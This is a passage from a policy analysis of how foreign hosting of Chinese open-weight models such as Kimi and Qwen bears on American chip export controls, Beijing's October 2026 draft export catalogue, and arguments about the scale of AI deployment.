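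Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed the clearest plan at a roundtable that the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held in May. As Cheung and Wang describe it, the plan would divide open models and other open-source technology into three tiers. The last column below shows what each tier would mean for foreign hosting.

| Type of technology | Rule in Chen's proposal | What a foreign host could run |
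|---|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | The developer files with a regulator | New models as soon as the developer publishes them |
| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment | New models that pass the assessment |
| Core technology affecting national security | In principle no open release, or only a limited one under strict control | Only earlier models, unless Beijing allows a limited release |

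Other scholars would base the limits on specific dangers. Huang Li wants a list of models that developers may not publish, including any whose weights could help someone make parts of a biological or chemical weapon or find flaws in computer systems. The test for finding flaws could cover many models, because a model that is very good at programming is usually good at finding flaws in programs. A developer might then have to choose between publishing a weaker model and keeping its best one closed.

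### The draft of 16 October

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that companies cannot export or need permission to export. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The ministry describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

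Beijing would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and restrict the other 26. The Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the bans cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, as well as AI agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Neither description fits an ordinary release of Kimi or Qwen, though much depends on how officials define sensitive data.

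The draft would control the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but it exempts access through APIs, websites, apps and online software services, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). If Moonshot's next model contained restricted technology, Moonshot could answer requests from Germany on its own servers in China without an export licence, but giving the weights to a host in Frankfurt would count as exporting the technology.

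The draft exempts technology that developers or researchers have already made public, so K3 and the Qwen models that people have downloaded should be unaffected. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and the commerce ministry said most AI technologies would remain freely exportable. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) describes the licensing for open releases as automatic. If officials have to approve every application, the licence would be little more than advance notice, but if they can refuse one, Beijing could stop a particular release without writing a new rule.

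So neither American nor Chinese export rules would restrict published technology. But Beijing can regulate the first release of a Moonshot model, because Moonshot is in China when it publishes. American officials see the model only after it is public.

Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad would also get simplified licensing. Alibaba, for example, could move a restricted model to its own data centre in Singapore more easily than it could give the model to a foreign host. The draft therefore favours services that Chinese companies control, wherever the servers are.

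A separate rule took effect on the day the draft came out, as EconoTimes' *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft* (2026) notes. It requires exporters to register certain transfers of technology abroad. On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. Registration gave the government a record of who was exporting what, but it gave foreigners no new access because they had long been using both companies' models.

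Registration hasn't stopped major releases. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, almost three weeks after the rule took effect. The ministries took comments on the draft until 15 November and could change it before making it final. The most important details for foreign hosts are how Beijing defines a restricted model and whether officials can refuse a licence for an open release.

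### Reasons for Beijing to keep weights open

Cheung and Wang see China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to its shortage of chips. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model once they have its weights, and developers around the world help improve it. Open weights also let Chinese government offices, banks and armed forces run a model offline on secret data, without depending on a company that could cut them off.

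Only some of these benefits depend on foreigners having the weights. Moonshot could give them to Huawei or a Chinese ministry under a private agreement, but it would lose the help of foreign programmers and much of its publicity abroad. Restrictions would also create a diplomatic problem for Beijing. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which China presents as a way to bring AI to developing countries. Restricting the best models soon afterwards would make that promise less credible, unless Beijing gave friendly governments special access.

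A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little for China's security, because few organisations have enough chips to run them at a scale that could threaten China. The United States has enough chips, but it also has stronger models of its own. This argument is weaker for cyberattacks, because a criminal group might need only a few rented servers to search for software flaws. It also depends on China staying behind. If a Chinese laboratory took the lead, publishing its model would give American companies a stronger model than their own.

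Beijing is therefore more likely to hold back a few especially capable models than to end all open releases. Even a narrow rule could greatly affect foreign hosts, because it would most likely cover the models Chinese developers use to compete at the top of the market.

### If the best models were available only by API

Suppose Beijing stopped Moonshot from publishing the weights of Kimi K4 but let it sell access through its API. Foreign hosts would keep running K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot would have to answer every request for K4 on chips it controlled.

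Serving K3.1 Pro's traffic on OpenRouter in late November could have required up to about 11,000 H100s. If K4 were the same size and attracted the same traffic, Moonshot would have to find up to that many chips for OpenRouter's customers alone. If K4 also used twice as many parameters for each token, Moonshot would need up to about 22,000.

Moonshot could use chips in China, but that would leave fewer for its Chinese customers and for training. It could rent chips in Malaysia or Japan, but 11,000 H100s is about 15 times the licence threshold in the American remote-access rule. American policy would then affect K4's reach abroad much more than it affects K3.1 Pro's. Beijing's exemption for APIs would push foreign customers towards servers that Moonshot controls, and Washington's rule would limit how many of those servers could use rented American chips abroad.

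A deal between the two governments could ease the shortage. In one scenario in the Rhodium Group study, Trump allows Chinese companies to rent American computing power through the big American clouds. Moonshot could then run K4 in an Amazon data centre without publishing the model's weights, and keep control of the service and the income. But it would have to trust Amazon with the weights, it might need an export licence from Beijing, and Washington could end the arrangement by changing the rental rules.

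Not every customer would follow the model to Moonshot's API. An American bank that refuses to send data to China, for example, would stay with K3.1 Pro or switch to an American model. Li Zixuan of Z.ai has said that his company has to publish its weights to enter the American market because "people just don't accept your API". If only half of the hosted traffic moved to Moonshot, the company would need half as many extra chips, and other developers would gain the rest of the customers.

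The effect would be gradual because an order from Beijing would not delete the copies of K3.1 Pro on American servers. Users who want the strongest model would notice first, but they would have other choices if DeepSeek, Alibaba or an American developer kept publishing good models. A restriction on Moonshot alone would mainly shift its hosted customers to those competitors. If the restriction covered every leading Chinese developer, foreign hosts would have to rely on American and European models for new releases.

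## Does foreign hosting weaken the deployment-scale argument?

Foreign hosting greatly weakens the deployment-scale argument about Chinese AI's reach abroad, but only slightly weakens the one about AI use inside China. Supporters of chip controls often make both arguments together.

### What supporters of the argument claim

Lennart Heim, then a researcher at the US think tank RAND, gave one of the fullest versions of the deployment-scale argument in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, an interview from shortly before DeepSeek published R1. He warned against judging the controls by whether China could train a good model, because a company can probably find enough chips for one training run but still lack enough to serve everyone who wants to use the model. It might support one million users instead of ten million. With fewer users, it would collect less data and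 revenue, so it could buy fewer chips for its next model. Heim added that a country with ten times as much computing power could put ten times as many AI agents to work on AI research.

In April 2025 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made a similar argument against sales of Nvidia's H20. Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion, and IFP warned that they would use the chips to develop frontier models and deploy those models at scale. Much of its case was about development, since developers also use inference to write training data and to let a model practise tasks. In *Ban the H20*, Somala distinguished "innovation" from "diffusion", meaning how widely a country uses AI, and argued that both increasingly depend on inference capacity. More recently, CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute* called computing power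 the deciding factor now that Chinese and American models are nearly equal.

Three separate claims run through these texts, and foreign hosting challenges a different premise in each.

| What a chip shortage limits | Premise that foreign hosting challenges | Does the premise hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI's users abroad | A model can have only as many users as its developer's chips can serve | Fails for published models |
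| AI use in China's economy, research and armed forces | Chips abroad can't relieve a shortage in China | Stands, apart from a small saving |
| Developers' revenue and data | Developers gain only from customers they serve themselves | Partly fails for revenue, mostly stands for data |

### Users abroad

In Heim's example, the nine million people the developer can't serve have to wait only if the model is closed. Once the weights are public, the number of people who can be served is limited by the total number of chips that all willing hosts have.

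In February 2025, Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* identified the weak point as one of the assumptions behind American policy, that the United States could largely contain Chinese AI competition to China's home market. The reasoning was that SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's AI chips, would be so busy with domestic orders that Huawei couldn't equip data centres abroad. This prediction about hardware held up well for at least the first year. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) put Huawei's production at 805,000 AI chips in 2025, well short of Chinese demand, and said the company wasn't yet exporting any.

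Rhodium Group noted that American cloud providers relieved the pressure on DeepSeek's overloaded app in early 2025 by hosting its models themselves. The chip shortage had limited DeepSeek's own service, but it didn't stop other companies from running the models, so DeepSeek didn't need Huawei to build data centres abroad.

Feldgoise, Dohmen and Bresnick, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, see a paradox in the Trump administration's aim for American companies to lead in both chips and models. American companies already design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google have more than half of the cloud market. But every data centre that American companies build or equip in Latin America or South-East Asia can also run Qwen or Kimi, so selling infrastructure can take customers away from American model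 developers. The three researchers also say that China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers overseas. That claim may be too strong for the traffic visible on routers, because China could probably have served that traffic if it had given foreigners priority.

More American chips abroad would raise the Chinese share only if hosts and their customers had a reason to prefer Chinese models, since the chips run American models just as well. According to AI Frontiers, many companies and governments want open models for privacy and customisation, and most of the best ones are Chinese. This reflects a weakness in the models American developers publish, so if Amazon's Ergo or its successor caught up with Kimi, the same servers could spread an American model.

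Some critics conclude that Washington is controlling the wrong layer of the technology. Jason Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that chips are only one part of a system in which the choice of model also matters. An opinion article in The Hill argues that openly shared Chinese models are a more pressing threat than China catching up with the best American laboratories. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that export controls still cause costs and delays, but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of restrictions, and suggest that the restrictions sped this up by forcing China to build cheap, open technology.

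The critics are right about adoption, since a programmer in Nairobi choosing between Qwen and an American model has no reason to care how many chips Alibaba owns. But a narrowing gap in model quality is weak evidence of how much AI each country can run, and nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have advanced with unlimited chips. Washington can also restrict chips and support American open-weight models at the same time.

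### Chinese models without Chinese companies

Supporters of the controls can much more easily defend a narrower claim, that a chip shortage keeps Chinese companies, if not their models, from serving the world. A shortage still limits a developer's own website and API, as well as any model whose weights the developer keeps private. It also makes it hard for China to sell computing infrastructure, as the historian Chris Miller pointed out in the ChinaTalk interview, because a country that needs all its chips at home has none to export.

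Whether that should satisfy Washington depends on how much the United States gains when American companies host the models. These companies control the service. Fireworks, for example, decides which models to offer and to whom, and it can replace Kimi when a better model appears. Heim gave the example of GitHub, which switched its coding tool from an OpenAI model to Anthropic's Claude with a simple change of API. He doubted that models create any lasting dependence.

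The financial effects are more mixed. Hosts and chipmakers earn most of what customers pay for a hosted Chinese model, but American developers of closed models may lose more than the hosts gain. Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that cheap Chinese models undercut American AI services and reduce the leverage the United States would have as the world's supplier. Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models cost on average a sixth as much per token as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. At that ratio, a company that moves $600 of work from a closed American model to a Chinese one on an American host pays $100. American sellers of AI together lose $500 in revenue, unless the lower price leads the company to use much more, while the customer, which may well be American too, saves $500.

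Hosting on American-owned servers also leaves the service open to American pressure. Washington could make Amazon stop serving a sanctioned developer's model, but it would have far less power over an Alibaba data centre in the same country. Using that power can also promote Chinese models, though. In June 2026, a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, promising borderless access, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model based on Qwen the day after that. Both models must have been in preparation long before the order, so it can't have caused them, but it gave their makers good publicity.

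### AI use inside China

Foreign hosting helps users in China only by serving customers whom Chinese companies would otherwise have served. The visible traffic would save China only 2% or 3% of its inference load. Even 100 trillion tokens a day from Chinese models hosted abroad would equal a fifth of what China uses.

Chinese companies could in principle buy access to the models from foreign hosts, for example by sending requests from Shanghai to a server in Singapore. But they would have to send their business data abroad, and a host that supplied large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies might now need an American licence. The Chinese armed forces would be very unlikely to send secret documents to an American server.

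Open weights may even strengthen this part of the deployment-scale argument. Suppose China has a fifth as many chips as the United States, but its developers' designs get twice as many tokens from each chip. China could then run two-fifths as much AI as the United States. Once the developers publish those designs, American hosts can use them too, and China can again run only one-fifth as much.

In 2025, Somala worried about the opposite outcome. If the controls left China with a fifteenth as much hardware as the United States but its models were 30 times as efficient, it could run twice as much inference. Somala put the inference cost of OpenAI's o1 at 27 times that of DeepSeek's R1, which is close to the 30-fold advantage in this scenario. But R1's weights were public and DeepSeek had described its methods in detail, so American companies could adopt them, and China's efficiency would then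 no longer offset its lack of chips.

Foreign hosting is therefore a poor objection to the claim about China's own use of AI. There are better ones, and the most basic is that China may not be short of inference capacity. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, call the shortage a myth and point to significant overcapacity at Chinese cloud providers. Miller had noticed earlier that AI chips reportedly cost less to rent in China than in the United States. Somala attributes part of the surplus to companies that bought chips during China's rush to build language models in 2023, then gave up on their models and left many of the chips idle.

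That evidence is mostly from 2025 or before, and demand has grown enormously since. Kotasthane and colleagues themselves mention that Chinese cloud providers have come under pressure to raise their prices, which fits a tight market better than a glut. In January 2026 Justin Lin of Alibaba's Qwen team told a Beijing conference that meeting delivery demands took up most of the team's computing resources. Some Chinese companies may well have idle chips while others have too few, especially if the idle ones are old or scattered across small data centres. Open weights help put idle chips to use in China, because a provincial cloud company can run Qwen on chips that would be useless for training.

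Another objection is that Beijing causes part of the shortage. Brookings compares Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports with its treatment of Visa and Mastercard, which it kept out of domestic payments for years while a Chinese card network developed. Mastercard processed its first domestic transaction in China in 2024. Chinese officials also had reason to doubt that American supplies would last, because Washington restricted the H20 and then allowed it again within a few months in 2025. As long as Beijing holds back H200s, looser American rules on that chip would add little to China's supply. But Chinese companies have paid large sums to rent the newer Blackwell chips abroad, which suggests that the American limits on those chips still matter.

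A shortage also affects some users more than others. If the armed forces needed 2% of China's inference capacity, the government could still give it to them after the controls had halved the total. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* calls chip shortages the most significant threat to China's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Brookings cites the analyst Paul Triolo, who argues that the Chinese military can meet its needs with domestic chips. These views are compatible, because an army can have enough chips while the rest of the country has too few. The controls more plausibly limit AI in small companies, hospitals and offices, whose work Beijing would consider less urgent.

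Chip controls probably limit some industrial uses of AI much less than they limit large language models. Heim acknowledged that China may already lead in computer vision, which can spot faulty parts on a production line, and many of these systems need far fewer chips. But the more Chinese companies turn to agents, the more inference capacity they will need. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes Chinese policymakers as more interested in efficiency and wide adoption than in a race to artificial general intelligence. If that is right, a shortage of inference capacity affects their main priorities.

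### Revenue and data for the next model

Heim argues that having few users leads to a weak next model, which assumes that a developer gets usage data and revenue only from the customers it serves itself. Licences like Kimi K3's weaken the assumption about revenue, because Moonshot can collect a share of sales made on other companies' chips. DeepSeek gives up that income. Neither company gets much usage data from foreign hosts, so the assumption about data mostly holds.

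Moonshot might receive at most $105 million a year for its OpenRouter traffic, which is too little to noticeably narrow the spending gap between Chinese and American companies. According to Chan's April 2026 testimony to the House Select Committee on China, Alibaba planned to spend more than $53 billion on AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each.

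Chinese developers may also be limited more by chips than by revenue. DeepSeek's chief executive, quoted by IFP, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". A developer that can't buy the chips it wants gains less from another $100 million than an American rival would. Heim recognised another weakness in the argument, which is that the Chinese state can subsidise companies with few customers.

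Direct restrictions on development seem more serious, because foreign hosts can't make up for a developer's loss of chips or distillation. In November 2026 The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* described Chinese developers under pressure as Washington restricted their access to chips and American rivals tried to stop distillation.

Kotasthane and colleagues point out that developers can also improve their models without foreign users, with industrial data from Chinese factories and logistics companies that use AI. They argue that export controls can't affect this process because the controls target training chips. But they overlook the chips needed to run the models in those businesses. A shortage of inference capacity would slow the collection of industrial data too, though less where small models are good enough.

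Foreign hosting also affects American developers' revenue, which Heim's chain leaves out. If a customer moves from Claude to a hosted Qwen model, Alibaba may earn nothing, but Anthropic has less money for its next model. Closed models still account for nearly three-quarters of spending on OpenRouter, so the loss looks limited so far. It could grow if open models became good enough to replace closed ones for difficult work.

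### What each side concludes about selling chips

Nvidia's supporters and critics can both point to Chinese models running on American chips. Supporters see this as evidence that American hardware has become the standard. Their argument, which CNAS (2025) describes but rejects, is that companies that build their expertise on Nvidia's chips and software tend to stay with them, so more of the money spent on AI, including China's, strengthens American companies. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, similarly equated winning the AI race with market share.

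Critics say the same fact shows that selling a chip gives the seller no influence over the model. CNAS compares AI chips to generators, whose manufacturer doesn't control what the owner powers with them. AI Frontiers notes that Chinese developers trained 100 of the 103 models they created in 2024 on American hardware. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* warns that business leaders have promised before that selling technology to China would keep it dependent, and that the United States went on to lose its lead in other important industries.

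The spread of Chinese models on American servers gives little support to selling chips to China, because it doesn't show that more chips there would be harmless. A chip sold to Fireworks can run Kimi for users outside China, but it can't help a factory in China or train Kimi K4. Alibaba could use the same chip to serve those users, serve Chinese factories or train a model.

Foreign hosting also weakens part of the commercial case for selling chips to China. Moonshot wants foreign companies to host its models, so it already helps adapt them to Nvidia's chips. Nvidia therefore keeps some of the software advantage its supporters worry about losing, even without selling to China. It still risks losing the market inside China, where Hugging Face says open models and domestic chips reinforce each other. In June 2026, Brookings declared that market lost. Some H200s have arrived since, but too few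 to make much difference.

IFP argued in 2025 that Nvidia couldn't make enough chips for all its buyers, so every chip sold to China was one that an American or allied customer didn't get. If that is still true, a sale to Alibaba could mean fewer chips for an American hosting company.

Sales to other countries are a harder case. David Sacks, one of President Trump's technology advisers, warned that much of the Global South would choose Huawei chips with DeepSeek models if American technology were harder to buy. Dean Ball, who drafted Trump's order on exporting American AI, worried that even data centres built with American subsidies might run "models from China or elsewhere". AI Frontiers favours renting out chips in American data centres over selling them. Renting would make it easier to see who uses the chips, but it wouldn't prevent them from running Chinese models, which Amazon already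 serves from the United States.

Selling fewer chips to Brazil wouldn't solve it either, because Brazilian companies would also have fewer chips for American models. Ball's own suggestion is more promising. American developers and cloud companies would build data centres abroad together and run American AI services in them. A buyer that wants full control of its model would still prefer open weights, so American developers would have to offer good open-weight models too.

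The dispute reached the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) had reported on his statement to Congress two days earlier. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, opened by raising chip smuggling and Chinese developers who remotely use American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He said the race with China was not "some esoteric debate about open or closed systems", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, warned about the Chinese military using American technology. Both senators were concerned with what Chinese organisations can do with chips, and foreign hosting leaves that part of the case for controls largely intact.

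### Whether ample chips would mean fewer open weights

The controls may have encouraged Chinese developers to publish their models. *American AI is locked down and proprietary. It's losing* describes open release as a way to turn a US-made shortage of computing power into an advantage in distribution. Kyle Chan, in Scientific American, also attributes open release partly to the shortage. If so, developers with ample chips would publish less and serve more of the world's users themselves.

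To see why a shortage could matter, suppose customers want to buy $100 million of a model's output a year, the computing costs half of what they pay, and half of them would stay with the developer if it published the weights. The table shows what the developer would have left after paying for computing.

| Developer's chips can serve | Weights stay private | Weights public, hosts pay 30% | Weights public, hosts pay nothing |
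|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million of sales | $15 million | $36 million | $15 million |
| $100 million of sales | $50 million | $40 million | $25 million |

A developer with few chips sells all it can whether or not it publishes the model, so publishing costs it nothing and any licence fee is extra income. If it has ample chips, publishing costs it $10 million or $25 million. It would then publish only if openness brought in enough new business, for example another $34 million of sales by hosts that pay the 30% licence fee.

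The example probably makes privacy look too attractive, because many Western companies wouldn't buy from a Chinese developer however many chips it had.

Kotasthane and colleagues reject the shortage explanation. They argue that if it were right, companies with few chips would publish their models and companies with many would keep theirs closed. But Alibaba, which has China's largest cloud business, has published more than anyone, and Meta published Llama without facing export controls. They also attribute DeepSeek's pause in new registrations in January 2025 to poor planning for a sudden rush of users.

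These comparisons are weaker than they look. Alibaba has many chips but also a huge number of customers, and by Lin's account its Qwen team was stretched. Alibaba also kept its best models closed for much of 2026. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has explained that the company can profit when customers rent its cloud servers to run free Qwen models. More chips could therefore give Alibaba more reason to publish, but would give Moonshot, which has no large cloud business, less reason. Meta's example shows that a company can have other reasons to publish, but a chip shortage could still add to them.

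Another explanation is that developers publish their models when they are behind. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in March 2024 that publishing a leading model would very likely be irrational, but that laggards might do it. By August 2025, after Kimi K2's release, he described openness as partly a belief and partly a market strategy. The effects of chip supply and rank on the decision to publish are hard to separate, because ample chips would help Moonshot catch up, and a leading company has more to lose by giving its model away.

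If a chip shortage encourages Chinese companies to publish their models' weights, the controls have helped Chinese models spread abroad, and supporters of the controls should count that as a drawback. But removing the controls might not reduce Chinese influence, because some users outside China would move from American hosts to Moonshot's own service, where the company has more power over them.

Release dates could help test whether a chip shortage leads Moonshot to publish its weights so soon. The company published K3's weights about ten days after unveiling the model and K3.1 Pro's after twelve. If it got many more chips and then began waiting months to publish, the shortage was probably part of the reason for the earlier quick releases. Kotasthane and colleagues expect Beijing to encourage delays of around six months from about late 2028, so the test would have to rule out government pressure.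 Moonshot's stock market filing, once public, could also help by showing how many customers the company turns away and what it earns from hosts.

Two events could provide better evidence. If Beijing let the H200s in Hong Kong into the mainland, several developers would get more chips at once, and researchers could see whether those that received the most became slower to publish. Developers could also lose rented chips under the American remote-access rule after 17 February 2027, when the grace period for existing data centres ends. If a shortage of chips drives them, those developers should then publish sooner or seek more deals with foreign hosts.
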